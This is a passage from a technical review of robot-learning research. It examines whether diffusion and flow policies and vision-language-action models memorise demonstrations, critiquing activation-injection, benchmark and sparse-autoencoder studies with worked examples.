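They also found little evidence for the usual explanation, multi-modality. When several actions should be equally good, the actions that flow policies generated from different noise formed a single cluster. Averaging 64 generated actions reduced success only slightly, from 97% to 95% when pushing a T-shaped block and from 80% to 76% on Tool Hang. If some actions had gone left around an obstacle and others right, their average could have sent the robot straight into it.

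Another test replaced the human demonstrations for Tool Hang with those of a policy that always acts the same way in the same situation. Flow still did better than regression, by 72% to 64%, but it had led by 78% to 58% with human demonstrations. Its lead fell from 20 points to 8, so variation in human behaviour may explain much of the original lead, unless the new demonstrations were easier to learn for some other reason.

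To find out what does help on precise tasks, Pan and colleagues reduced flow to two steps in what they call a minimal iterative policy, or MIP. The network first guesses the action from the observation, then receives 0.9 times its guess and improves it:

$$\hat{a}_0 = \pi(o, 0, 0), \qquad \hat{a} = \pi(o,\, 0.9\,\hat{a}_0,\, 0.9)$$

The last input tells the network which step it is performing. During training, both steps must output the demonstrated action $a$, and the second receives $0.9a + 0.1z$, where $z$ is random noise. If the demonstrated movement is 2 cm and $z$ is 0.5, the second step receives 1.85 and must output 2. The second step therefore learns to correct a slightly wrong guess. MIP uses no noise when the robot acts, so it always gives the same action for the same observation and cannot choose at random between left and right.

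| Policy | Noise during training | Several trained steps | Success on Tool Hang |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | No | No | 46% |
| Straight flow | Yes | No | 54% |
| Residual regression | No | Yes | 33% |
| MIP | Yes | Yes | 74% |
| Flow, nine steps | Yes | Yes | 66% |

*Average success with one network architecture, as reported by Pan and colleagues. Only flow also learns a distribution of actions.*

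Noise and repeated steps matched flow only when combined. MIP is less dependable in some settings. On an image-based assembly task called Square, with a different architecture, its best checkpoint succeeded in 90% of episodes, but its last five checkpoints averaged 4%, compared with 93% for flow.

Pan and colleagues think the two ingredients help when the robot has drifted away from the demonstrations. On held-out demonstrations, MIP and flow predicted actions no better than regression. But after small disturbances, their actions were closer than regression's to combinations of the expert's actions in nearby situations. The researchers call this closeness manifold adherence and say they don't know what causes it.

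Much of this is compatible with retrieval. Pan and colleagues also attribute the lack of multi-modality to sparse data: two demonstrations rarely show different actions for nearly the same observation, so the network can learn one action for each observation and switch quickly between them. A lookup table would do the same, and it would have excellent manifold adherence because it outputs the expert's own actions.

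But a policy can adhere to the manifold without replaying a chunk. Suppose the expert's chunks in two nearby situations were (2, 2) and (3, 3). The blend (2.5, 2.5) is an exact combination of the two, so it adheres to the manifold as well as a copy does, yet its similarity score is 0.5. The chunk (2, 3) is not a combination of the two, so it would count as a departure. Pan and colleagues' measure therefore can't distinguish copying from blending, but He and colleagues' similarity score can, at least for two neighbours.

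The two studies differ on why diffusion policies perform well. He and colleagues attribute the performance to memorisation, and their comparison with ACT suggests that a policy without denoising interpolates instead. But ACT also has a different architecture, and in Pan and colleagues' benchmarks, architecture often mattered more than the choice between generative training and regression. The replay could therefore come from denoising or from fitting a large network to few examples. To tell which, one could train regression, MIP and flow policies with the same architecture on the 30 cup demonstrations and compute the similarity score for each.

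## Replaying one task's activations during another

A policy that replays recorded movements should fail when someone moves the object it has to grasp, and many VLAs do. The standard test for them is LIBERO, a simulated benchmark whose four main suites have ten tasks each. Many models succeed in more than 90% of its episodes. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) repeats the tasks, changing one thing at a time. When the objects in the Goal suite started in new positions, π0.5, the successor to π0, succeeded in 38% of episodes, and OpenVLA and π0 never succeeded. The official protocol runs 200 episodes for each suite and type of change, according to *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action* (2026), so a score of zero is unlikely to be due to chance.

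Other changes do less damage. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) varies seven things, including the camera, the lighting and the object layout. In its examples of failure, the model looks for a moved object in the wrong place, mistakes a nearby object for the target plate, or hits an added object. But in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), π0.5 still succeeded in 86.7% of this benchmark's episodes with noisy camera images.

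The problem persisted in late 2026. *RageVLA* (2026) reports that strong LIBERO models collapse when the objects' positions or the task changes, and that average scores hide this. OpenVLA scores 0.52 overall on LIBERO-PRO but solves none of the tests that change positions or tasks. If all five kinds of change count equally, it must average 0.87 on the other three. *RageVLA* concludes that the models have learned to replay trajectories.

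These failures alone don't prove that the policies store a list of movements, because a reactive mapping that has only ever seen the cup within a few centimetres of one spot might also take the hand to the cup's old position. Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) looked for the cause inside the networks. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, they conclude that the policies hold motor programs bound to workspace coordinates, meaning movements that go to a fixed place on the table wherever the object is.

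### The injection

Their main experiment, activation injection, overwrites the policy's activations at every step $t$ of a destination task $B$ with those from the same step of a source task $A$.

In π0.5, *Not All Features Are Created Equal* replays activations in the action expert, which has 18 layers, numbered 0 to 17, and uses flow matching to generate 50 future actions at a time. The main experiment overwrites the activations in layers 16 and 17. If the destination episode outlasts the recording, the injection stops and the policy continues by itself. An earlier version of the paper says this happened in fewer than 5% of episodes.

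To decide which task the robot is following, Grant and colleagues compare the direction of its action $a_t$ with the actions from normal runs of both tasks:

$$\Delta_t = \cos(a_t, a_t^A) - \cos(a_t, a_t^B)$$

The cosine is 1 for two actions in the same direction and 0 for two at right angles. If $\Delta$ is above 0.05, the action counts as following the source. If it is below −0.05, it counts as following the destination. Values in between are ties. The override rate is the share that follows the source after the ties have been removed:

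$$\text{override rate} = P(\Delta > 0.05 \;\text{ given }\; |\Delta| > 0.05)$$

The formula is for single steps, but the researchers report the results as shares of episodes.

Suppose the source task moves the hand forwards, (1, 0), and the destination task moves it sideways, (0, 1). If the robot moves by (0.9, 0.2) after the injection, the cosines with these directions are 0.98 and 0.22, so $\Delta = 0.76$ and the robot is following the source. If it moves by (0.7, 0.7), $\Delta = 0$, a tie. Ties are unavoidable when both tasks need nearly the same movement. For directions (1, 0) and (1, 0.1), $\Delta$ can't reach 0.05 when the robot follows either task exactly.

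Suppose five of ten episodes follow the source, one follows the destination and four are ties. The override rate is 5/6, or 83%, although only half of the episodes follow the source.

### Results from five models

Grant and colleagues ran the experiment on five VLAs. OpenVLA-OFT, a version of OpenVLA, outputs continuous actions by regression. The other four (π0.5, GR00T N1.5, X-VLA and the smaller SmolVLA) use flow matching.

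| Model | Action direction, ties excluded | Action direction, ties included | Hand velocity, ties included |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 99.6% | 99.6% | – |
| X-VLA | 99.8% | 39.5% | 52.8% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.4% | 77.9% | – |
| GR00T N1.5 | 57.0% | – | 6.7% |
| SmolVLA | 52.1% | 52.1% | – |

*Share of injected episodes that follow the source task, as reported by Grant and colleagues. SmolVLA's classifier has no tie band.*

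Counting the ties doesn't change π0.5's rate, but it lowers OpenVLA-OFT's and especially X-VLA's. In the earlier version, 60% of X-VLA's results are ties, so its 99.8% rate covers only the other 40%. Since 39.5% is almost exactly 99.8% of that 40%, hardly any of the ties favoured the source.

The choice of measure matters more for GR00T. Its episodes followed the source 57.0% of the time when judged by action direction, but only 6.7% of the time when judged by hand velocity. Ties make up only 5.6% of the velocity results, so they can't explain the difference. An action also includes rotation and the gripper, so it can resemble the source's action while the hand goes elsewhere. Hand velocity more directly tests a claim about where the arm goes, and the velocity results for GR00T don't support that claim. GR00T never completed the destination task either, so the injection seems to have disrupted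 one task without producing the other.

The metric for OpenVLA-OFT is unclear. One table in the paper lists the model's rate as based on action direction, but another passage describes the cosines as coming from hand velocity.

An injection might also make the arm perform some trained movement simply because it is a large disturbance. To test this in π0.5, Grant and colleagues injected random vectors with the same length as the source activations. Of 50 episodes, 22% followed the source, 42% followed the destination and 36% were ties. Excluding ties, the override rate was 34%, compared with 99.6% for the real activations. In a second test with 200 episodes and no tie band, the rate was 45.5%, close to the 50% expected by chance. The random vectors were at least as far from π0.5's normal activations as the real source activations were, so the content of the recording matters.

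This control also helps interpret the lower rates in the table. A robot that ignored the injection would score near 0%, and one that followed neither task would score near 50% without a tie band. GR00T's 57.0% combines 85.6% on Goal, 52.2% on Object and 33.3% on the suite of long tasks, so only the Goal result is far above 50%.

For π0.5, Grant and colleagues also compared the hand's whole path with the source and destination paths. They used dynamic time warping, which matches the points of two paths while allowing one to run faster than the other, then averages the distance between matched points. The hand's path was closer to the source than to the destination in 87.0% of 338 episodes. On Goal, the injected path was on average 0.105 from the source and 0.232 from the destination, while the two tasks' normal paths were 0.190 apart, so the arm followed the source path only approximately.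 On the long tasks, the path was closer to the source in only 45.8% of 24 episodes, which Grant and colleagues attributed to injected episodes that ended early.

However, most of the π0.5 evidence doesn't show whether the arm is going to a place or to an object. Of the 1,968 episodes, 1,614 come from the Goal suite, where all ten tasks share one scene. The source task's objects are therefore present in the destination task, normally in the same places, so an arm that goes to the source's coordinates also goes to the source's object. Distinguishing the two requires moving the object away from those coordinates, which the researchers did on a real robot.

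### A real arm and a displaced block

Grant and colleagues trained π0.5 on seven tabletop tasks with a UR10e, an industrial robot arm, using 335 demonstrations. Without injection, the model succeeded in 160 of 210 trials. They then chose two tasks and injected activations from each into runs of the other, again at layers 16 and 17.

The robot performed the source task in all 26 trials in one direction and in 18 of 26 in the other. In the remaining eight, it began by reaching for the source task's target but failed to grasp it because the target was a soft toy. The robot almost never performed the source task without injection or with random vectors, and the random vectors made the arm move incoherently.

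Next, the researchers moved the source object 10 to 15 cm and injected the same recording. In all 50 trials, the arm went to the recorded position and closed its gripper on empty air, or picked up the wrong block if one was there. When they swapped two blocks, the robot stacked them smoothly but in the wrong colour order. Moving the object about one centimetre was enough to make the grasp fail.

When given the source task's instruction without injection, the robot reached for the displaced object. Grant and colleagues conclude that the binding to coordinates comes from the injected program. But an injection this late in the network would produce the same 50 results even if the policy had no such program.

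### Why the recording decides the movement

Layer 17 is the last layer of the expert. Flow matching starts from noise $\epsilon$ and adds a series of velocities $v_k$, which the network computes from the output of this layer. With π0.5's ten steps, the finished chunk is

$$A = \epsilon + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{k=1}^{10} v_k$$

Replacing the output of the last layer replaces every velocity. The camera images still pass through the rest of the network, but they can no longer affect the action. Only the starting noise can differ from the source run:

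$$A_{\text{injected}} = A_{\text{source}} + (\epsilon_{\text{new}} - \epsilon_{\text{source}})$$

For example, suppose one number in the source chunk started from noise of 0.4 and ended at 2, so the velocities added 1.6. If the new run starts from −0.3, a working policy would add 2.3 and still reach 2. Replaying the recorded velocities adds only 1.6, so the number ends at 1.3.

Grant and colleagues confirmed this in simulation. When they reused the source's noise, the injected policy output exactly the source's action. With fresh noise, the errors in two tests had magnitudes of 2.18 and 3.73, compared with 1.03 for the action itself. They therefore reused the source's noise in every call on the real robot. Most of the simulated experiments did not, so their actions contain an error that can be larger than the action itself. The errors are random and may partly cancel over an episode, which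 could be why the direction is still so reliably closer to the source's.

On the UR10e, the injection therefore amounts to playing back recorded actions. Even a purely reactive policy with no stored coordinates would move the arm to the old position and close the gripper on empty space, as in the earlier example of the injected reach.

In another control, Grant and colleagues tested whether the binding came from too few demonstrations by training π0.5 on 168, 512 and 1,693 episodes of the Goal tasks. Injection overrode the destination task in 54 of 54 episodes each time, compared with 1 of 54 without injection. They take this to mean that the number of demonstrations doesn't affect the binding. But by the same reasoning as before, replacing the last layer should work in any of these policies, whether the policy has memorised its movements or computes them from the scene.

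They also acknowledge that the coordinates could be relative to the surrounding scene instead of the robot's workspace, and suggest testing this by shifting the entire simulated world. With the last layer overwritten, the result of this test would also be predetermined, because the arm would repeat its recorded movement wherever the world was.

The robot's behavior after the recording ended is better evidence about the policy, because by then the network was computing its own actions. The robot cycled through fragments of its trained tasks at their trained coordinates. This fits the idea of bound programs, but the replay had left the arm in an unusual situation. This behavior also has to be weighed against the uninjected runs, in which the robot reached for the displaced object.

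### Half strength

Grant and colleagues also varied the strength of the injection, by mixing the source activations with the ones the policy was computing:

$$h = (1-\alpha)\,h_{\text{live}} + \alpha\,h_{\text{source}}$$

One experiment varied the injection strength to test whether the injected program switches on only at full strength or gradually biases the movement. It used seven pairs of Goal tasks, with five episodes per pair at each strength, and kept the destination task's instruction.

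| Strength $\alpha$ | Followed the source | Completed the destination task | Cosine with source | Cosine with destination | Estimated share of source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 of 35 | 34 of 35 | 0.36 | 0.90 | 0% |
| 0.25 | 4 of 35 | 19 of 35 | 0.48 | 0.78 | 44% |
| 0.5 | 34 of 35 | 3 of 35 | 0.71 | 0.31 | 75% |
| 0.75 | 35 of 35 | 5 of 35 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 94% |
| 1 | 35 of 35 | 4 of 35 | 0.55 | 0.15 | 100% |

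*Injection at different strengths in π0.5, as reported by Grant and colleagues. The last column is a rough estimate explained below.*

Because half strength already redirects nearly every episode, they rule out a switch that needs full strength and describe the effect as a graded bias. Simple averaging would produce much the same pattern. The mixing happens twice, once at layer 16 and again at layer 17. If layer 17 roughly preserves the proportions of its input, its own output already contains a share $\alpha$ of the source before the second mixing. The final share is then

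$$\alpha + (1-\alpha)\alpha = 1-(1-\alpha)^2$$

This is 44% at a strength of 0.25, so the destination should usually win, and 75% at 0.5, so the source should win, as it did. Two sets of activations near the output that combine roughly in proportion are therefore enough to explain the experiment, without a motor program.

The table also shows that an episode can count as following the source even when its actions match the source's only loosely. At full strength, the override rate was 100%, but the average cosine with the source's actions was only 0.55. Without injection, the cosine with the destination's own actions was 0.90. The actions resembled the source's more closely at half strength, perhaps because the network could still remove some of its starting noise.

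### Steps out of order

Because a motor program has an order, the timing of the replayed activations should matter. Normally, activations from the tenth step of the source recording overwrite those at the tenth step of the destination run, even if one robot is grasping while the other is still reaching. Grant and colleagues tried using dynamic time warping to align the two by phase of movement. They also shuffled the order of the source's steps.

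On nine pairs of Goal tasks with six episodes each, the override rate was 100% in the original order, 94.4% with alignment and 87.0% with shuffling. Alignment barely changed the order of the injected steps for many of these pairs. In three further versions of π0.5, alignment changed about 70% of the injected steps, and the override rate fell to 67–69% with alignment and 70–72% with shuffling. Without injection, the override rate was never above 5.6%.

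So order makes a difference, but most of the effect remains when the steps are shuffled, partly because of the metric. Suppose the source task moves the hand forwards for five steps and then up for five, while the destination task moves it left. If we shuffle the source's steps, about half of them still match the source's direction at that moment. The others are at right angles to both tasks and count as ties, so the override rate is 100% even though the hand never makes the original movement.

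These tests make it unlikely that a badly timed recording caused the override, since better alignment made it weaker. But a high override rate doesn't show that an ordered movement was preserved. The hand's path and the successful replays on the UR10e are better evidence of that, although in those replays the order came from the recording.

### Earlier layers

Injecting activations further from the output would leave the network more computation to do, and so show more about how it turns a scene into a movement. Grant and colleagues tested this in OpenVLA-OFT on 180 pairs of tasks. For each pair, they ran episodes with the injection at layer 0, 8, 16 or 24, at the last layer, or at all layers. Excluding ties, the override rate was between 90.8% and 100% on every suite.

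The results combine all the layers, so the early layers may have worked less well than the others. About a fifth of the results were ties and a sixth of the episodes used layer 0, so every layer 0 episode could in principle have been a tie without lowering the reported rate.

Even a perfect result at layer 0 would be ambiguous. If the injection there replaces everything, including the information from the camera, it is like showing the policy the old images. A reactive policy would then produce the old actions, just as it does when we replace its output. Grant and colleagues also overwrote layer 16 alone in π0.5. The destination task then succeeded in only 1.3% of episodes on Goal, but we can't tell from this failure where the arm went.

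A more informative test would overwrite only the expert's early activations while the vision-language part continued to process the current images. If the arm then performed the source task and went to the object's new position after the object was moved, the injected activations would contain something like a goal. If it went to the old position even though the current images could still influence it, there would be much stronger evidence that the activations store coordinates.

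### Injecting into one pathway

π0.5 and SmolVLA have a vision-language part and a separate action expert, so the researchers could inject into either. In π0.5, the two had different effects. Injecting into the expert made the arm reach for the wrong place, whereas injecting into the vision-language part usually made it stall. Grant and colleagues infer that the vision-language part selects the goal and the expert generates the movement. Separate experiments, in which an edit to the vision-language part restores a missing goal, support the first half of this more directly.

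In SmolVLA, 78.6% of episodes followed the source after injection into the expert, but only 25.6% did after injection into the vision-language part. The model's overall rate of 52.1% is the average of these two rates and is not close to either. In MetaWorld, another set of simulated tasks, the overall rate was only 12.4%.

The earlier version attributes SmolVLA's lower rate to the way its two parts exchange information at every layer. The injection was also weaker in SmolVLA, which might explain the lower rate just as much. In the other models, Grant and colleagues replaced a layer's entire output. In SmolVLA, they could replace only what one component of the layer adds to the signal, and the rest passed through unchanged.

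The difference between SmolVLA's two pathways is less affected by this, because the researchers used the same method for both. But the expert is closer to the motors, so changing it would probably affect movement more directly even if both pathways helped choose the goal. Stalling is also ambiguous. The expert might stop because it received no usable goal, or because the replayed activations conflict with its other inputs.

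Grant and colleagues also tried to separate goals from movements within one layer. In layer 17 of π0.5's expert, they identified the 20 of 1,024 dimensions that best distinguish four tasks. Across five pairs of tasks, the destination task failed completely in four when they injected all the dimensions, but when they injected only those 20, it succeeded every time in three pairs and 67% of the time in a fourth. They see this as evidence that goal and movement are separable. However, injecting the 20 dimensions didn't redirect the robot, so the test doesn't show that those dimensions select a goal. The result could simply mean that replacing 2% of a layer has little effect, since replacing 15 dimensions linked to movement had the same small effect.

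### What the robots do without injection

Policies running normally provide better evidence for a link to coordinates. In one of the long LIBERO tasks, π0.5 failed on all 25 starting layouts in one consecutive series but succeeded on 23 and 20 of the 25 layouts in the neighbouring series. X-VLA also failed on all 25 and succeeded on 24 of 25 neighbouring layouts. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded on 23 of the layouts where the other two policies failed, so those were solvable.

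Grant and colleagues take this as a sign of coordinate-bound programs. The result does show that success can depend sharply on where objects are. But a policy that responds to object positions and has learned the wrong response for some of them could fail in the same way. We would need to know where the arm went in the 25 failures to tell these explanations apart. A coordinate-bound program should move the arm to a place where the object stood in training. He and colleagues' lookup-table account of diffusion policies would predict the same.

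The fault could also lie in vision. According to Grant and colleagues, Huang and colleagues (2026) saw a trained π0.5 collapse in the same way on a real robot and blamed drift in the visual encoder. Grant and colleagues instead place the problem later, in the action pathway, because their probes could still decode the relevant information with more than 99% accuracy. But the policy may not use all the information that a probe can decode, so the probe results alone don't establish where the fault lies.

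*RageVLA* describes a more selective intervention on a policy that receives object positions as an explicit input. The researchers changed only those positions and left the rest of the network to work normally. This altered the robot's behaviour even in LIBERO's original layouts, where a memorised movement would have been enough. The policy's performance also fell far more slowly than π0.5's as the researchers moved objects further from their usual places. These results show that the policy acts on the positions it receives. Researchers could test π0.5 similarly by changing only its internal estimate of an object's position, if they can find one, and checking whether the arm follows.

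## Sparse features for movements and for remembered episodes

Overwriting a whole layer changes everything the layer represents, so it can't isolate the activations that produce a grasp. A sparse autoencoder splits the same activations into features that researchers can inspect and change one at a time. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on activations from π0.5 and OpenVLA. They found a few features that respond to movements such as grasping and carrying across tasks, and many more that respond in only a handful of episodes. They interpret most of these narrow features as memorised sequences from particular demonstrations, which would be evidence for stored plans.

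Their SAEs keep a fixed number of the largest entries at each step (100 in π0.5's vision-language part and 64 in its action expert) and set the rest to zero. Before training the SAEs, the researchers averaged the activations of all the tokens in a layer at each time step. In π0.5's vision-language part, 768 tokens represent camera images and only about 21 represent text, so the average mostly reflects the images.

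The LIBERO activations come from 1,693 demonstrations of 40 tasks. For the other main dataset, DROID, which contains recordings of real robot arms in many environments, Swann and colleagues sampled 2,000 episodes with 1,545 different instructions. They inspected 120 randomly chosen features from the two models and judged 95 interpretable, meaning that the feature's activity coincided with a recognisable event or visual state. An interpretable feature can still be narrow, for instance if it responds only to one office.

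### Measuring how general a feature is

To sort thousands of features automatically, Swann and colleagues compute statistics for each one:

- Episode coverage $c$ is the share of episodes in which the feature is active at least once.
- Mean onset count $\bar{o}$ is how often the feature switches on per episode, averaged over the episodes in which it is active.
- Relative run length $\bar{\ell}$ is the average length of an active stretch, divided by the length of the episode.

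Suppose a dataset has ten demonstrations of 100 steps each. In eight, the robot moves two objects, and in the other two it only presses a button. One feature is on for five steps at every grasp. Another is on throughout a single demonstration and off in the other nine.

| | On at every grasp | On throughout one demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Episode coverage | 8/10 = 0.8 | 1/10 = 0.1 |
| Mean onset count | 2 | 1 |
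| Relative run length | 5/100 = 0.05 | 100/100 = 1 |
| Probability of being general | 0.75 | 0.08 |

*Statistics for two invented features. The last row uses the classifier for LIBERO described below.*

The classifier is a logistic regression, which adds up weighted statistics and converts the total into a probability with the function $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$. For LIBERO it is

$$P(\text{general}) = \sigma(-4.20 + 1.89\,\bar{o} + 1.80\,c + 0.52\,\bar{a} - 0.36\,\bar{\ell})$$

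Here $\bar{a}$ is the feature's average peak activation, which we set to 0.2 for both invented features. Swann and colleagues fitted the weights to 30 features they had labelled by hand, half general and half memorised. When they left out each feature in turn and fitted the classifier to the others, it predicted the missing label correctly all 30 times. But they had used similar statistics to choose the labels and had excluded ambiguous features, so this accuracy is weak evidence of how the classifier would do on harder cases.

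The classifier also depends heavily on how many times an event happens in an episode. If each of the eight demonstrations contained one grasp instead of two, the grasp feature's onset count would fall to 1 and its probability to 0.31, so it would count as memorised. With the LIBERO classifier, a feature that switches on once per episode can't reach a probability of 0.5, even if it does so in every episode, unless its peak activation is close to 1.

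The classifier labels some features as memorised even though they appear general. One feature in π0.5 is active at the start of 73% of LIBERO episodes, when the arm is in its home position, but the classifier labels it memorised. Another responds to grasping lids, whether metal, glass, paper or plastic, and is active in 116 of the 135 DROID episodes whose instructions mention a lid. The classifier labels it memorised too, because lids are rare in the dataset and the feature stays on for most of an episode. Swann and colleagues give both examples and expect their method to undercount general features.

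### How many features are general

| Model and dataset | Layers | Features | General | Memorised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, LIBERO | Layer 5 | 2,044 | 1.6% | 98.4% |
| π0.5, LIBERO | Four layers together | 7,175 | 2.6% | 97.4% |
| π0.5, DROID | Layer 5 | 2,046 | 5.1% | 94.9% |
| π0.5, DROID | Four layers together | 6,649 | 10.8% | 89.2% |
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-Goal | Layer 8 | 1,775 | 0.5% | 99.5% |
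| OpenVLA, LIBERO-Goal | Five layers together | 9,389 | 0.4% | 99.6% |

*Labels assigned by the classifiers of Swann and colleagues. For π0.5, the table covers only the vision-language part.*

The researchers conclude that larger and more varied datasets produce more general features. This is plausible, but they fitted a separate classifier for DROID, with different weights. The DROID classifier gives our one-grasp feature a probability of 0.70, compared with 0.31 from the LIBERO classifier, so part of the difference between the datasets could come from the classifiers. Another problem with the OpenVLA result is that the appendix names a model fine-tuned on LIBERO's Spatial suite, although the activations come from the Goal suite.

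Swann and colleagues avoided the problem of different weights by using the same dataset and classifier to compare several versions of π0.5 trained on DROID, including one trained with knowledge insulation. Knowledge insulation stops the action expert's error signals from changing the vision-language part, so that learning precise movements doesn't damage what that part learned earlier. The vision-language part still learns about actions by predicting them as tokens.

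The median probability that a feature was general was 0.206 with insulation. Without it, the median was 0.190 after 10,000 training steps and about 0.18 after 30,000, 60,000 and 90,000. Episode coverage and run length also moved in the expected directions. These differences are small and involve only one insulated model, and Swann and colleagues call for more rigorous evaluation. Narrow features can still dominate with insulation, as they do in both π0.5 models in the table, which were trained with it.

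In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) argue that the large share of memorised features results from averaging the tokens and naming features by hand. They train SAEs on individual tokens, with four times as many features as the layer has dimensions. A fixed rule then matches features to a preset list of concepts, such as "bowl grasped" or "gripper closing next". A name counts only if, in episodes not used to choose the name, the concept is true at least 90% of the time when the feature fires.

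In OpenVLA, the rule produced names that held for new starting positions and for an unseen task. It produced no such names for individual neurons, random directions or an SAE trained on an untrained copy of the model. So general features exist in OpenVLA, and averaging could hide some of them. But finding many general features doesn't show that most are general, because the rule selects features that match a concept. Swann and colleagues also tried separate SAEs on text tokens and on averaged camera images, and found fewer than ten general features per layer.

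### A remembered movement or a familiar scene

A feature that stays on at a nearly constant level throughout a demonstration can't by itself contain the movements, because its value is about the same when the arm reaches, grasps and lifts. It could select a movement stored elsewhere in the network or indicate that the robot is in a familiar scene.

The averaging makes scene recognition especially likely because most of the tokens come from images, and a table, a wall and a lamp look much the same in every frame of an episode. An SAE could represent that constant background with a feature that stays on throughout. One feature from DROID responds most strongly to chess pieces in one office, but also responds more weakly to chess boards in other scenes. Swann and colleagues use it as an example of a feature that falls between memorised and general.

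A policy could recognise a scene under any of the three descriptions of a skill. An action lookup table has to recognise a familiar observation before it can retrieve the recorded actions, but a reactive policy could recognise the same scene and still compute each movement from the current positions of the hand and the cup. A feature's coverage shows how specific the feature is to certain episodes, but it doesn't show how the rest of the network uses it.

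Swann and colleagues amplified some memorised features while the policy was running. Sometimes the arm moved in a particular direction, and sometimes the robot seemed to repeat a remembered behaviour. These results are qualitative, so they don't show how often such features select a movement.

A better test would be to switch on one of these features in an unfamiliar scene and compare the hand's path with the one in the original demonstration. If the paths matched, the researchers could move the object, as in the proposed test of the action expert's early layers, to see whether the feature selects a stored trajectory or a more flexible behaviour.

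### Turning features up

Swann and colleagues report clearer effects for general features. They steer with the feature's direction from the tenth time step to the end of the episode. π0.5 receives a new observation after every five actions, so it can respond to the steering's effects.

One feature is normally active when the gripper is above an object and about to grasp it. When Swann and colleagues turned it up in three LIBERO tasks, the robot approached the object and hovered there without picking it up. Another feature is active while the robot carries an object to its destination. Turning it up made the robot skip the grasp and go straight to the destination in all three tasks, and in one the robot pushed the basket out of the way. These features therefore influence parts of a skill that occur in several tasks. But the researchers also found many features with clear meanings that had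 little or unpredictable effect when turned up.

The effect also depends on the layer. When the researchers changed random features at the same strength, the hand moved most for changes to the first layer of the action expert. Changes to the last layer of the vision-language part had no effect. Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, explain that π0.5 discards this layer's output before the action expert can use it. The four-layer shares in the table still include this layer's features.

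An earlier method finds directions for steering without training an SAE. Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, use the feed-forward part of each layer, which computes a weighted sum:

$$\text{FFN}(x) = \sum_i f_i(x)\,w_i$$

Each neuron $i$ has an activation $f_i(x)$ that depends on the input and a fixed vector $w_i$ that makes some words in the model's vocabulary more likely. Häon and colleagues group neurons whose vectors make related words more likely, such as words for slow movement, and set every activation in the group to a chosen number.

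A simulation experiment compared "fast" and "slow" groups of 10 or 20 neurons in OpenVLA on ten long tasks, with ten runs per task. The hand moved 27.7% further on average with the fast groups than with the slow ones. The difference ranged from negligible to 1.4 standard deviations, depending on the size of the group and how strongly the neurons were changed.

They also steered π0-FAST, a version of π0 that outputs actions as tokens, on a UR5 arm. The training data included high, low, fast and slow movements, but didn't label them as such. In ten runs per condition, steering with the "low" neurons produced the lowest paths, while the "high" neurons had little effect. The "slow" neurons made the movements smaller, but the "fast" neurons did not make them larger. Random neurons made little difference, and adding the corresponding words to the instruction had a weaker effect than steering.

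In the speed experiment, though, the robot executed only the normal policy's actions, while the researchers recorded what the steered policy would have done at each moment. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the robot would still complete the task if it moved slowly.

The method may not extend easily to other kinds of words. Jin and colleagues tried using it to make a real robot approach red or yellow chips. The results overlapped with those from random vectors, and changing the instruction worked better. Their experiment was not a direct replication, because it used π0.5 and colours instead of π0-FAST and movement.

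Steering a feature can also move the robot in the opposite direction from the feature's name. When Ahmed and colleagues fixed individual features at high values in OpenVLA, the arm moved as expected for 12 of 14 movement concepts, and the share of steps in the named direction rose from at most 25% to at least 92%. But in π0.5, steering a feature that reliably predicted movement along the positive $x$ axis reduced the share of such steps from 36% to 6%. With random features, the share was 48%.

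### Turning features off

A feature could influence movement when researchers turn it up but contribute little during normal operation, so Jin and colleagues tested what happens without it. To find important moments in the robot's movement, they first approximated the hand's path with straight lines, using as few points as possible while staying close to the path. These points often mark a grasp, a release or a change of direction. The researchers then grouped similar moments within each task and looked for features whose activity changed around them.

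Jin and colleagues compare each feature's sequence of activations with simple shapes for a pulse, a step up and a step down, after subtracting the average from each shape. For example, over five steps centred on a grasp, a feature with activations (0, 0, 1, 1, 1) switches on at the grasp and scores about 1.1 for a step up. A feature with constant activations (4, 4, 4, 4, 4) scores 0, even though it is more active on average.

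To remove a feature, they change only its contribution to the SAE's reconstruction. If $z'$ is the feature list with one entry set to zero, then

$$h' = h + \text{Dec}(z') - \text{Dec}(z)$$

where Dec is the SAE's decoder. Whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct stays in $h$. This is important because reconstruction alone can stop a policy from working. When the researchers replaced OpenVLA's activations at layer 16 with the SAE's reconstruction, success fell from 68% to 0%, although the reconstruction captured 99.9% of the variance. In π0.5, success stayed above 95% at every layer they tested.

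Jin and colleagues trained these SAEs on individual tokens, citing Grant and colleagues' finding that tokens must be processed separately to preserve a VLA's actions. Swann and colleagues trained SAEs on averages that describe the state of a whole layer, so a similar replacement would discard the differences between the layer's tokens.

| Part of the policy | Normal success | Features that change at events | Most active features | Random features |
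|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, layer 31 | 68.0% | 48.8% | 63.5% | 68.7% |
| π0.5 vision-language part, layer 11 | 96.8% | 94.2% | 94.0% | 95.8% |
| π0.5 action expert, layer 5 | 96.4% | 0.8% | 0.2% | 73.0% |

*Success after removing one feature at a time, averaged over the features chosen by each method, as reported by Jin and colleagues.*

In OpenVLA, features linked to events matter more than features that are just very active. In π0.5's vision-language part, removing one feature changed the average success rate by less than 3 percentage points at every layer, regardless of how the feature was chosen. The removed features could still matter, because others may carry the same information. When the researchers removed 16 random active features together from that part's first layer, success on the Goal suite fell from 97.8% to 8.0%.

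In the action expert, removing one highly ranked feature almost always made the robot fail, which is too broad an effect to identify a particular skill. In a further test, removing features chosen for one task reduced success on another task nearly as much. Removing a feature specific to grasping should disrupt the grasp but leave the reach intact, and we can't tell from a success rate whether that happened or the arm became unstable.

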